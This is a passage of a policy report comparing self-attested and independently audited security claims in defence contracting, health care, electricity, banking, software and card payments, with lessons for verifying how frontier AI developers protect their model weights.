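MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted that in January 2021 it reported a score of 104, which is what a contractor would get with one serious gap and one minor one. It also admitted that in July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told it that its score was actually −142.

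The difference is 246 points on a scale that spans 313. Foley & Lardner (2025) report that the consultant found MORSECORP had failed to implement 78 per cent of the 110 required measures, leaving about 24 in place. The missing measures were worth 252 points, or 81 per cent of the total available. Because the two percentages are similar, the company was missing important and minor controls in roughly equal proportion, and a few heavily weighted items cannot explain the low score.

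MORSECORP's score of 104 is unlikely to have been right when the company reported it in January 2021. Some controls may have lapsed in the eighteen months between the two assessments, but the company would have had to dismantle most of its security before the consultant arrived. It also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, and under the department's method nobody can score a system without a plan.

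MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, eleven months after it learned of the lower figure from its consultant and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The consultant's estimate was much better, but the company was paying for the assessment and could decide whether anyone else saw it. The same would be true of a penetration test or private audit at an AI company, unless the contract gave the assessor a right to report the result to a regulator or customer.

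In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million and accepted responsibility for the facts above. The government also alleged that the company had asked for payment while knowing it did not comply. The settlement resolved that allegation without a court ruling. Foley & Lardner point out that the settlement doesn't mention any breach or loss of CUI, so the case is evidence of a false score and not of a theft.

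### How the False Claims Act pays insiders

The False Claims Act is a US law against submitting false claims for government money. In a case like MORSECORP's, the request for payment is the false claim, because the contractor is billing under a contract whose security terms it knows it has broken.

A private person who knows about this can sue on the government's behalf. At first, only the court and the Justice Department receive the complaint, so investigators can gather evidence before the company knows about the suit. If the government recovers money, the person who sued gets a share. The Whistleblower Law Collaborative, whose client brought the MORSECORP suit, dates it to January 2023. The subpoena followed two months later. The client received $851,000, or 18.5 per cent of the settlement.

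The arrangement encourages people inside the company to report what they know. An engineer who can see that half the workstations lack multifactor login has better evidence than anyone reading the database, and a possible payment of this size partly compensates for the risk to their career. The arrangement also gives executives reason to think a false score may be exposed.

Whistleblowers have a case only if the company claimed government money and the security failure made that claim false. A blog post exaggerating how well a frontier developer protects its weights would not be a request for payment. A developer that sold services under the defence clause could be sued over the security of the systems that hold the government's information, but its weights might be stored elsewhere.

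The law may also discourage companies from having their scores checked. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies MORSECORP as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessor gave it a lower one, in this case −142. Other contractors might respond by correcting their scores promptly, but they might also avoid hiring outside assessors so that they never receive a lower score.

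### Why MORSECORP is not the average contractor

The MORSECORP settlement was the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on NIST's controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). On 3 November 2026 the department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The government alleged that the companies lacked security plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). It again alleged no particular breach.

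These few companies are a selected group, because each case needed someone who knew about the problem and was willing to sue, and government lawyers who thought the evidence and the money at stake justified years of work. A contractor that reported a score of 104 but deserved 95 would probably never face such a case.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 contractors overstate their scores by 246 points and the rest report accurately. The average overstatement is then about 2.5 points. If the other 990 each overstate by 50 points instead, the average is about 52. A case like MORSECORP's could come from either group, and an observer who knew only about the prosecuted case could not tell which.

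A fair estimate needs pairs of scores, one from the contractor and one from an independent assessor, for companies that weren't selected on suspicion. The government's high-confidence assessments routinely produce such pairs, because the contractor must submit its own score before the assessors begin. The differences would show the typical error and how often large errors occur. They might not represent all contractors, though, because a contractor that expects an inspection may score itself more strictly, and the department may inspect critical programmes more often than others.

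### The certification programme and its suspension

The Defense Department, also now called the Department of War, designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to replace some of this trust with outside checks. A contractor's level depends on the information it handles. Contractors at the second level have to meet the same 110 requirements, with almost no credit for partial work.

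| Level | Information covered | Who assesses, as designed | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information from a federal contract | The contractor | Self-assessment in force |
| 2 | CUI | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract | Self-assessment in force; outside assessment suspended |
| 3 | Certain CUI that needs more protection | A Defense Department assessment centre | Suspended |

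The department planned to introduce these checks in phases. Self-assessment under CMMC began on 10 November 2025, and wider use of outside assessors was to follow on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended that second phase and all later phases, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. During the suspension, officials may ask only for self-assessments. They must remove requirements for outside and government certifications from open tenders and existing contracts, as reported in National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*.

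Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores and affirm them every year, and the False Claims Act still applies. The department also says it will carry out "select government-led assessments". But most companies' scores still depend on their own judgement, as MORSECORP's did in 2021.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes by 27 October. The second phase was still on hold when a House subcommittee held a hearing about the programme on 18 November.

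### Cost, capacity and timing

The department justified the suspension mainly on grounds of cost. In the memo announcing it, the department's chief information officer called the burdens on contractors "significant and often prohibitive", especially for small ones. The Small Business Administration supported the decision and put the cost for an individual business at up to nearly $600,000, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the head of a five-person company said at the November hearing that he had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee.

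Such figures should be broken down before they are used to argue against outside assessment. The $200,000 would have covered preparation, the assessor, and any repairs needed to pass. A company that holds CUI already has a contractual duty to meet the security requirements, so much of the preparation and repair is work it already owes. Only the assessor's fee and the work of assembling evidence are costs of verification. If a company can afford to sign the contract only because nobody will check, self-assessment is cheaper partly because it buys less security. Cost is still a serious objection for small firms, which have to spread a fixed fee over very few contracts and may leave the defence market.

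Several witnesses at the hearing wanted the department to mark CUI more precisely so that fewer companies would need protection at this level. A manufacturer explained that she cannot simply remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing before sending it to a heat-treatment firm. The inspector general criticised the department's marking of CUI in 2019, so contractors have paid for at least seven years to protect information that officials had not clearly identified.

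Regular assessments also require enough qualified staff. When the inspector general recommended them in 2019, the department's testing office replied that it and other small offices didn't have the staff for site visits, and the Air Force replied that its contracting officers were not cybersecurity experts. Visiting all 12,075 contractors on the auditors' list every three years would take about 4,000 assessments a year. Many of those companies hold no CUI, but the list also leaves out subcontractors and smaller contracts. Accredited private assessors could take over most of the work, but each contractor would then choose and pay its own assessor.

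The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has a different complaint, that CMMC relies too much on assessments of a single moment. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that she received more than 1,100 responses from industry and that over half supported the pause. But a self-assessment also describes a single moment, and MORSECORP's self-assessment stayed in the database for nearly two and a half years. Continuous monitoring would answer her complaint better than a return to self-scoring, provided someone outside the company could see the results.

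Many contractors have continued with certification despite the Phase 2 pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a firm that carries out CMMC assessments. It found that 78.2 per cent were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2 from an outside assessor. Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to respond. The survey also suggests a commercial reason to continue, since only 23.3 per cent of the main contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors. Another 39.5 per cent had yet to decide.

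## Self-attestation in health care, banking, electricity and software

Like defence contractors, hospitals, banks, power companies and software makers have graded their own security. In a few cases, someone later compared their security with what they had promised or reported.

### Health care

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' records. Each organisation analyses the risks to its own electronic records, chooses safeguards and keeps the documentation, but doesn't have to sign a yearly statement. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, enforces the rules. In the early years, the office relied mainly on these self-assessments and rarely audited anyone without a complaint or a reported breach, as Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) explain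 in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND comparison of security rules in several industries.

The first proactive audits were a pilot that began in 2011 and covered 115 organisations. They found problems with how organisations analysed and managed security risks. The HHS Office for Civil Rights then audited 166 providers, insurers and clearing houses and 41 of their contractors, and published the scores in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). It picked the 166 at random within categories such as size and type, then randomly assigned 63 to an audit of security and the other 103 to an audit of privacy and breach notices. Each had ten working days to upload its documents, which auditors scored from 1 (compliant) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt).

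On risk analysis, 54 of the 63 scored 3 or worse, meaning their efforts were inadequate at best. Thirteen scored 5 and none scored 1. On risk management, 59 of the 63 scored 3 or worse. The contractors did about as badly, with 34 of 41 falling short on risk analysis and 36 on risk management.

Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the 2019 visits to nine defence contractors. If the 63 had been a simple random sample, the industry-wide failure rate for risk analysis would probably be between 75 and 92 per cent. But the auditors judged only documents, so a hospital with decent security and poor records would have scored badly. The office also left out organisations it was already investigating, which may have made the industry look slightly better than it was.

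The same audits suggest that the type of requirement matters. Organisations with a public website must post their privacy notice prominently on it, and 75 of the 100 with websites scored 1 or 2 on this requirement. Only 9 of 63 scored 1 or 2 on risk analysis. Because the office assigned organisations to the two audits at random, differences between the organisations are unlikely to explain this gap. A link on a home page is easy to provide and anyone can check it, while a risk analysis is private and open-ended. However, 67 of 103 organisations fell short on the notice's required content, which is also public, so visibility alone was not enough.

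HIPAA violations can lead to civil fines, or prison in the worst cases, but the audits rarely led to further action. More than 70 audited organisations had serious problems, but the Office for Civil Rights opened only three follow-up reviews, one of them about security, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). The 207 audits reached about one in 5,000 of the more than one million organisations HIPAA covers, so a seriously non-compliant organisation had less than a one in 100,000 chance of being audited and then reviewed. Complaints and breach reports added to the risk of punishment, but breach reports come only after the damage is done.

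The audits were also narrow. They tested at most 8 of the 180 requirements in the Office for Civil Rights' audit protocol, and only two of those, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. Nobody checked technical safeguards such as access controls. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the programme probably did little to improve cybersecurity. The Office for Civil Rights replied that it lacked money and staff, that the audits were voluntary, and that requiring organisations to fix problems could discourage them from taking part. It had carried out no audits since 2017, though it planned to start again later in 2024.

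### The electricity grid before 2005

In 1965 a blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry responded by creating the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote standards for keeping the grid stable. Utilities agreed to follow the standards and largely judged their own compliance. NERC could not fine utilities that fell short, and Mitch and colleagues report that some utilities did not fully comply.

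The main check on self-attestation in the electricity industry was a joint US–Canadian task force's investigation of the August 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people. The task force found that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its power lines and had not noticed that its alarm system had failed. It also identified several violations of NERC's standards. In 2005 Congress made the standards mandatory and provided for penalties.

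This is weak evidence about how accurate self-reports usually were, because the investigators looked only at the companies involved in the worst failure. Its relevance to security is also limited, because most of the standards concerned reliability. NERC adopted its first cybersecurity standard, a temporary one, in the same month as the blackout.

After the cybersecurity rules became mandatory, utilities still decided which of their assets were critical, and the rules applied only to systems that supported those assets. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that fewer than a third of the owners and operators of power stations had reported even one critical asset, and asked them to look again. Some of those that reported none may have been right, since many power stations are small. But a utility could avoid most of the rules without making a false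 statement about its security controls. An AI developer that decides for itself which copies of its weights need protection has the same freedom.

### Banks and SWIFT

SWIFT, a cooperative owned by financial institutions, carries payment messages between banks. In February 2016, thieves used Bangladesh Bank's connection to SWIFT to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and stole $81 million. A police investigator told Reuters that Bangladesh Bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 network switches. SWIFT's central systems had worked as intended, but SWIFT had no systematic overview of its customers' security.

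SWIFT then started a Customer Security Programme, in which each institution compares its SWIFT-related systems with a common list of controls and submits the result every year. The first list, published in 2017, had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls. SWIFT reported that 89 per cent of customers, who sent over 99 per cent of its traffic, had attested by the end of that year. SWIFT could not have inspected thousands of banks in those nine months, so self-attestation can cover an industry faster than inspection, but the 89 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the answers were true.

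Since 2021, SWIFT has required an independent assessment to support each attestation, partly to make the answers more accurate. The assessor can be an outside firm or a department of the bank that does not run the controls, such as internal audit. SWIFT can also order an external assessment of a particular customer.

The penalties are mostly indirect. SWIFT can report a non-compliant institution to its supervisor, and banks can ask to see each other's attestations before doing business. A bank deciding whether to trust a payment order has a direct interest in the sender's security. Few customers of an AI company have as strong an interest in whether somebody could steal its model weights.

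SWIFT's move to independent assessment suggests that it did not think self-attestation was reliable enough. Comparing each bank's last self-assessed answers with its first independently assessed ones would give the best evidence of how reliable self-attestation was. But the attestations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessors corrected many answers or confirmed nearly all of them.

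### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. It covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection from malware. Some of its requirements are precise, such as the rule that a firm must install updates for serious flaws within 14 days of their release.

To get the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire and a senior person signs a declaration that the answers are true. An assessor from a licensed certification body reads the answers but does not inspect the firm's systems. Cyber Essentials Plus has the same requirements, but an assessor checks that the firm meets them by scanning for weaknesses and examining a sample of computers and phones. A firm that gives a false answer can lose its certificate and any government contract that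 depends on it.

The two versions could be an almost ideal way to measure the accuracy of self-reporting, because a firm has to pass the questionnaire before it takes the test. The share of firms that passed the questionnaire and then failed the test would show how often the answers were wrong. The scheme's headline statistics count only certificates issued, not these failures. The failure rate might also understate the problem among other firms, because firms that choose Plus expect a test and may be more careful.

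The government often says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims. The controls may well prevent many simple attacks, but firms that get certified are probably also more careful in other ways. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scheme, let alone the added value of the test.

Testing a sample can also miss problems. If one laptop in 20 lacks an important update, a random sample of ten will include none of those laptops about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The assessor would still learn that most laptops were up to date, which a signed questionnaire cannot establish. Neither the questionnaire nor the test is designed to stop a foreign intelligence service.

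### SolarWinds' public security statement

The nearest equivalent to an AI company's security page is the security statement that SolarWinds, a US software company, published on its website before a major breach. The company said it limited access to its systems and enforced strong passwords, among other practices. No regulator had asked for the statement, and nobody outside the company routinely checked it. In December 2020, the public learned that Russian state hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, and that thousands of customers had installed those updates.

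In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that internal emails and presentations described weak passwords and employees with far too much access, while the company claimed otherwise on its website. SolarWinds denied misleading investors.

A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the fraud claim about the security statement to continue. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. He considered press releases and blog posts praising the company's commitment to security too vague to support a fraud claim, unlike the specific claims about access and passwords.

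In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims. It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the statement was false. SolarWinds paid the SEC nothing, though in 2022 it had agreed to pay $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit.

Under the ruling, a company that publishes a precise claim, such as one about who can reach its weights, takes more legal risk than one that promises "robust security", because investors can test the precise claim in court. A voluntary statement also doesn't have to cover any particular subject, so a company's lawyers can remove any sentence that worries them. A required form avoids this problem because every company must answer the same questions.

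### The US government's software form

The US government tried a self-attestation form for software suppliers after the SolarWinds attack. A 2021 executive order led to security guidance from NIST, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told agencies to collect attestations from their suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). CISA wrote a common form and set up a central repository for the completed forms. Agencies could use a producer's software only after the producer attested that it followed certain NIST practices, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate*.

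The chief executive, or someone with authority to bind the company, signed the form. It covered practices such as using multifactor login and separating the systems that build software from other systems. A knowingly false answer could be a federal crime, and possibly grounds for a False Claims Act suit like the one MORSECORP faced. A producer could also have an approved outside assessor examine its practices, but most producers needed only the signature.

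President Biden's Executive Order 14144 of January 2025 directed CISA to regularly validate a sample of attestations against supporting evidence, and encouraged officials to refer failures to the Attorney General. It also called for the form to become part of federal procurement rules. The Trump administration withdrew the procurement plan, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes, and also removed the sampling programme.

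On 23 January 2026, OMB rescinded the requirement to collect attestations. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but they must have their own policies for checking that software and hardware are secure enough. In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo*, a former Biden administration official said this was the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity.

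It is fair to call the form "unproven", but the criticism of it is unproven too. The sampling programme could have shown how many attestations were wrong, but the government ended it before it produced results. Vought's memo gives no figures for cost or accuracy. Letting each agency choose may produce better questions for risky products, but a supplier that could once answer a single form may now have to answer several.

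### RAND's comparison

Mitch and colleagues compared rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services used by the government, and contractors that hold classified or sensitive defence information. For each set of rules, they looked at who ran it, what it required, and how compliance was verified and enforced. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

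They concluded that self-assessment and self-attestation reduce administrative work but are not enough on their own to make firms comply. The direct evidence comes from the HIPAA audits and the 2019 visits to defence contractors. In both cases, officials had mostly trusted firms to assess themselves, then found widespread failures when they checked. Neither case had a comparison group of similar firms that expected regular inspections, so the researchers could not measure how much such inspections would have improved compliance.

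The finding is also about compliance, which may differ from security. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little public data on how secure the firms were under each set of rules to say which approach works best. Their ratings of possible arrangements for AI companies as giving high or low security are therefore informed judgements rather than measurements.

Outside checking can also fail. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanning tools used for payment card certification missed known flaws. Several people they interviewed criticised detailed requirements as too rigid, and one warned that firms may tick boxes instead of working out how to protect themselves. A security manager, however, preferred the detailed rules for classified information because they left little room for doubt. These views are partly compatible, because a precise rule makes a report easier to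 check even if it isn't the best defence for every firm.

### The case for self-attestation, and a dozen AI developers

Self-attestation costs much less than an inspection, and a company can complete it in days without letting outsiders see its network. It can also cover far more firms than any regulator could visit. The number of HHS investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while they were responsible for more than a million organisations. Without self-assessment, most of those organisations would not have been assessed at all.

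Self-attestation can also improve security directly. A firm that has to answer a specific question may discover that it doesn't know the answer. A written statement also gives a whistleblower or a court something to compare with the facts. Without MORSECORP's reported score of 104, the gap between its claims and its security would have been much harder to prove.

The argument from numbers is weak for frontier AI. If a dozen companies build the most capable models, 60 investigators would be enough to assign five to each company. Mitch and colleagues also think the small number of developers could allow closer and more tailored oversight than other industries receive. But the investigators would need rare skills, and AI companies would compete to hire the same people.

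Cost is also a weaker objection for these companies than for a five-person defence supplier. A $2 million audit would cost less than 3 per cent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The larger burden is probably on security engineers, who would have to spend time gathering evidence and answering questions instead of fixing weaknesses. A regulator could limit this burden by asking for records that the company already needs for its own monitoring.

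A yearly audit of an AI developer can be out of date within days, so self-attestation is useful if it supplements outside checks instead of replacing them. A company could report each important change promptly, and an assessor could later test whether the reports were complete.

The need for secrecy remains the best argument for self-attestation in frontier AI, because outside assessors add their own risk of unauthorised access, as in the Mythos Preview incident. SWIFT's rule partly addresses this risk, because an internal audit department can check the controls without taking evidence outside the company. But the department's staff work for the company, and the chief executive may control their budget. Government inspectors with security clearances would be more independent, though the company would have to trust the government with its secrets.

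There are so few frontier AI companies that a regulator could visit all of them and choose at random which controls, systems and dates to check. Suppose a company claims to have 100 controls, but five are missing. An inspector who tests 20 chosen at random has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. The company would also have to prepare all 100, because it could not know which ones the inspector would pick. The inspector should always test any control whose failure alone would expose the model weights.

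### Conditions that went with more accurate reports

None of these regimes has published a large set of self-reports alongside independent findings for the same firms, so any list of helpful conditions is partly inference. The evidence is best for precise requirements, because the HIPAA audits found different levels of compliance for the website notice and the risk analysis. However, those audits do not show whether organisations report honestly, because the organisations did not file self-reports.

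Outside checks clearly expose failures. It is harder to show that firms report more accurately when they expect a check, though SWIFT changed its rules on that assumption. The size of a penalty probably matters less than how likely firms think it is. HIPAA violations could carry prison sentences, but an audit almost never led to a follow-up. The evidence for requiring a named signatory is the weakest. A signature makes it easier to hold someone responsible later, but the US government ended its programme for checking signed software forms before anyone could learn whether the forms were accurate.

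| Regime | Requirements | Signatory | Checks | Cost of a false report or failure | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Some precise, but risk analysis open-ended | None for routine self-assessment | 207 document audits in 2016–17, mostly of randomly chosen organisations | Fines or prison, but few follow-ups | Good on risk analysis: 54 of 63 fell short. None on technical safeguards |
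| US grid before 2005 | Voluntary reliability standards | No general legal requirement | Investigation after the 2003 blackout | No fines | Thin: one disaster, mostly about reliability |
| SWIFT | Common list of mandatory controls | The institution attests | Independent assessment since 2021, internal or external | Report to supervisor, lost business | Thin: no public before-and-after comparison |
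| Cyber Essentials | Precise, such as updates within 14 days | Senior person | Assessor reads answers; Plus adds tests | Loss of certificate or contract | Thin: insurance figure affected by who chooses to join |
| US software form | Listed development practices | Chief executive or authorised delegate | Sampling planned in 2025, then cancelled | Possible prosecution | None: optional for agencies since January 2026 |
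| SolarWinds' statement | Chosen by the company | None required | SEC investigation after the breach | $26 million shareholder settlement; SEC case dropped | Unresolved: one company, and no court ruling on whether the statement was false |

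## Certificates and attack tests

Frontier developers can also cite outsiders' work as evidence of their security. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, cites security certificates and penetration tests (authorised attacks made to find weaknesses). These are better evidence than a company's own signed statement, but they cover only the systems the outsiders examined and the cases they checked.

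### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

SOC 2 is an examination designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's management describes a system, sets its boundaries and lists the controls it believes meet the institute's criteria. The security criteria are required, and management can add others, such as confidentiality or privacy. An accounting firm then examines the controls and gives an opinion. Oliver points out in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that only a licensed firm may do this work. The result is an attestation report, not strictly a certificate, although many companies display it as a badge.

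A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked effectively over a period, usually three months to a year. If a control requires two people to approve access, a Type I auditor might look at the approval system on 30 June, while a Type II auditor would also check a sample of accesses from the previous six months. The Type II report lists the tests and any exceptions. Auditors can give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions, so the list is often more informative than the opinion.

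SOC 2 reports have no formal expiry date, but customers usually expect a new one every year. A company can cover the gap between reports with a "bridge letter", a self-attestation by management that nothing important has changed. Management can also "carve out" a supplier's controls, such as a cloud provider's, from the company's report and rely on the supplier's own report for them.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation seeking certification defines the scope, assesses its own risks and can decide to accept some of them. It also explains which of 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. An accredited certification body reviews the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation follows them. Like the maturity scales, the standard covers how security is managed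 and doesn't specify an attacker that the organisation must be able to stop.

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services that federal agencies use. The provider defines which systems are part of the service, and the sensitivity of the government's data determines whether the service needs the Low, Moderate or High set of controls. The High set has about 400 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the draft SL5 standard extends. In the traditional process, an accredited assessor tests the controls and carries out test attacks on the service, and a government official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, relies more on automated evidence.

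| Scheme | Who sets the scope | What the assessor does | Result | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Company management | Examines design on one date | Accountant's opinion | No formal expiry; describes one day |
| SOC 2 Type II | Company management | Samples how controls worked over a period | Opinion, with tests and exceptions | No formal expiry; customers expect a yearly report |
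| ISO/IEC 27001 | The organisation | Reviews documents, interviews staff, samples records | Certificate for the management system | Three years, with at least yearly visits |
| FedRAMP (traditional) | Provider, subject to government review | Tests controls, scans and attacks the service | Government authorisation | Continues with monthly scans and yearly assessments |

### What the developers' certificates cover

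By 2025 Anthropic listed a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It also held a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which concerns how a company manages AI and is not mainly a security standard. OpenAI listed the same two security documents and said they covered its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. Google's reports and certificates covered cloud and office products, including the service that hosts its Gemini models.

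These descriptions list customer products and don't mention training clusters or unreleased weights. The full SOC 2 reports describe the systems in more detail, but companies normally show them only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public can't rule out that the audits covered more. Some controls probably protect both customer products and research systems. If the same login system controls access to the API and the research cluster, an auditor who tests it for the API also learns something about the cluster's security.

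An assessment of the API may also cover some copies of the weights, since the servers that handle customer requests need them. But a SOC 2 auditor mainly judges whether the company can keep its commitments to customers, such as protecting their data. Someone could copy an unreleased model from a research cluster without touching any customer data.

In 2025 federal agencies could use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's FedRAMP-authorised clouds, and OpenAI's through Microsoft's. Those authorisations cover the cloud provider's service, including the released models it hosts. They provide no evidence about the developer's own buildings, staff or training runs. An agency could reasonably rely on them when it uploads its documents, but would be wrong to treat them as an assessment of how the developer protects its next model.

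Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, suggests questions for anyone who receives a SOC 2 report, including whether it covers the service in question, when the testing took place, what has changed since and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. A customer concerned about the security of model weights would also need to ask which clusters and storage systems the report covers. If the developer answers "production systems", the customer still has to find out whether that includes where researchers keep checkpoints.

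### What 25 clean checks can show

Auditors rarely look at every use of a control. For one that operates many times a day, they often check about 25 cases. Suppose two-person approval fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are spread at random. The chance that 25 random checks find no failure is

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

The auditor would therefore miss the problem more than a quarter of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, the auditor would need 59 checks. If the control failed only 1 per cent of the time, an auditor making 25 checks would miss every failure 78 per cent of the time, and would need 299 checks for the same 95 per cent chance.

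Staff at the hypothetical company described earlier made 4,000 requests for access to weights in six months. A 5 per cent failure rate would mean 200 accesses without proper approval. If the auditor checked 25 requests and found no failures, they could conclude with the usual 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 11 per cent, which could still mean more than 400 accesses without proper approval.

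The calculation also assumes that failures are scattered over time. If all 200 happened on one day when the approval service broke down, an auditor who examined 25 randomly chosen days out of 181 would have an 86 per cent chance of missing that day. A single failure can be enough for a thief to copy a model's weights. If only one access out of 4,000 bypassed approval, a sample of 25 accesses would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including it.

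This is a good reason to check every record when a computer can do it. A program can easily match 4,000 accesses against 4,000 approvals. Sampling makes more sense for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the second person read the request before approving it. In either case, the auditor has to start from a complete list of accesses.

### Certified shops with known flaws

Sampling error can't explain every failure of outside assurance. Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which a joint council of the card brands maintains. Most online shops assess themselves with a questionnaire and hire a scanning company to probe their websites every quarter. Shops that process fewer than a million transactions a year generally don't need an on-site audit. Compliance does not guarantee security. The retailer Target was marked as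 compliant before it lost data on 40 million cards in 2013.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners by building an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required the owner to fix 26 of those before certification. The researchers ordered scans as ordinary customers would, fixed only what each scanner required, and rescanned until the shop passed. Six scanners completed the test, and four of those were officially approved.

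| Scanner | Approved | Advertised price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (shared technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that the shop sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two planted openings for SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. The shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanner, but some flaws are hard to find from outside even with that many attempts.

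The scanners also found flaws that they did not require the researchers to fix. All of them detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, but only two required a fix. Scanners 1 and 4 found 17 flaws and required fixes for 10. Rahaman and colleagues report that five of the six scanners broke the official scanning guidelines, though their abstract gives the number as six. Price was a poor guide to quality, because scanner 1 cost six times as much as scanner 4 and gave the same results.

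The researchers then ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 real websites that took card payments. Of these, 1,031 (86 per cent) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This is weaker evidence about certification than the experiment, since the researchers assumed that the sites had passed their scans, because banks require it, without checking each one. Some banks may not have been reading the reports. The study also did not test on-site audits, which can cover much more than a remote scan.

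A frontier developer's auditors would normally do more than run a cheap automated scan, so the 86 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often they go wrong. But a regulator could use the same method by planting known weaknesses in a test environment, asking an assessor to examine it and counting how many the assessor finds and insists on fixing. Few people who rely on SOC 2 reports have comparable evidence about the firms that write them.

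### The accusations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and similar documents. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who described working for one of Delve's customers, accused it of faking much of the process. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company supplied made-up evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before anyone had tested the controls. According to the post, nearly all of Delve's customers in the previous six months went through two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.

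Some of the allegations rest on leaked documents. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* repeats the accuser's claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared the same text. Oliver reports the accuser's claim that 321 of 322 public security pages hosted by Delve listed identical controls. DeepDelver describes such a page going live for the author's own company before it had done any compliance work.

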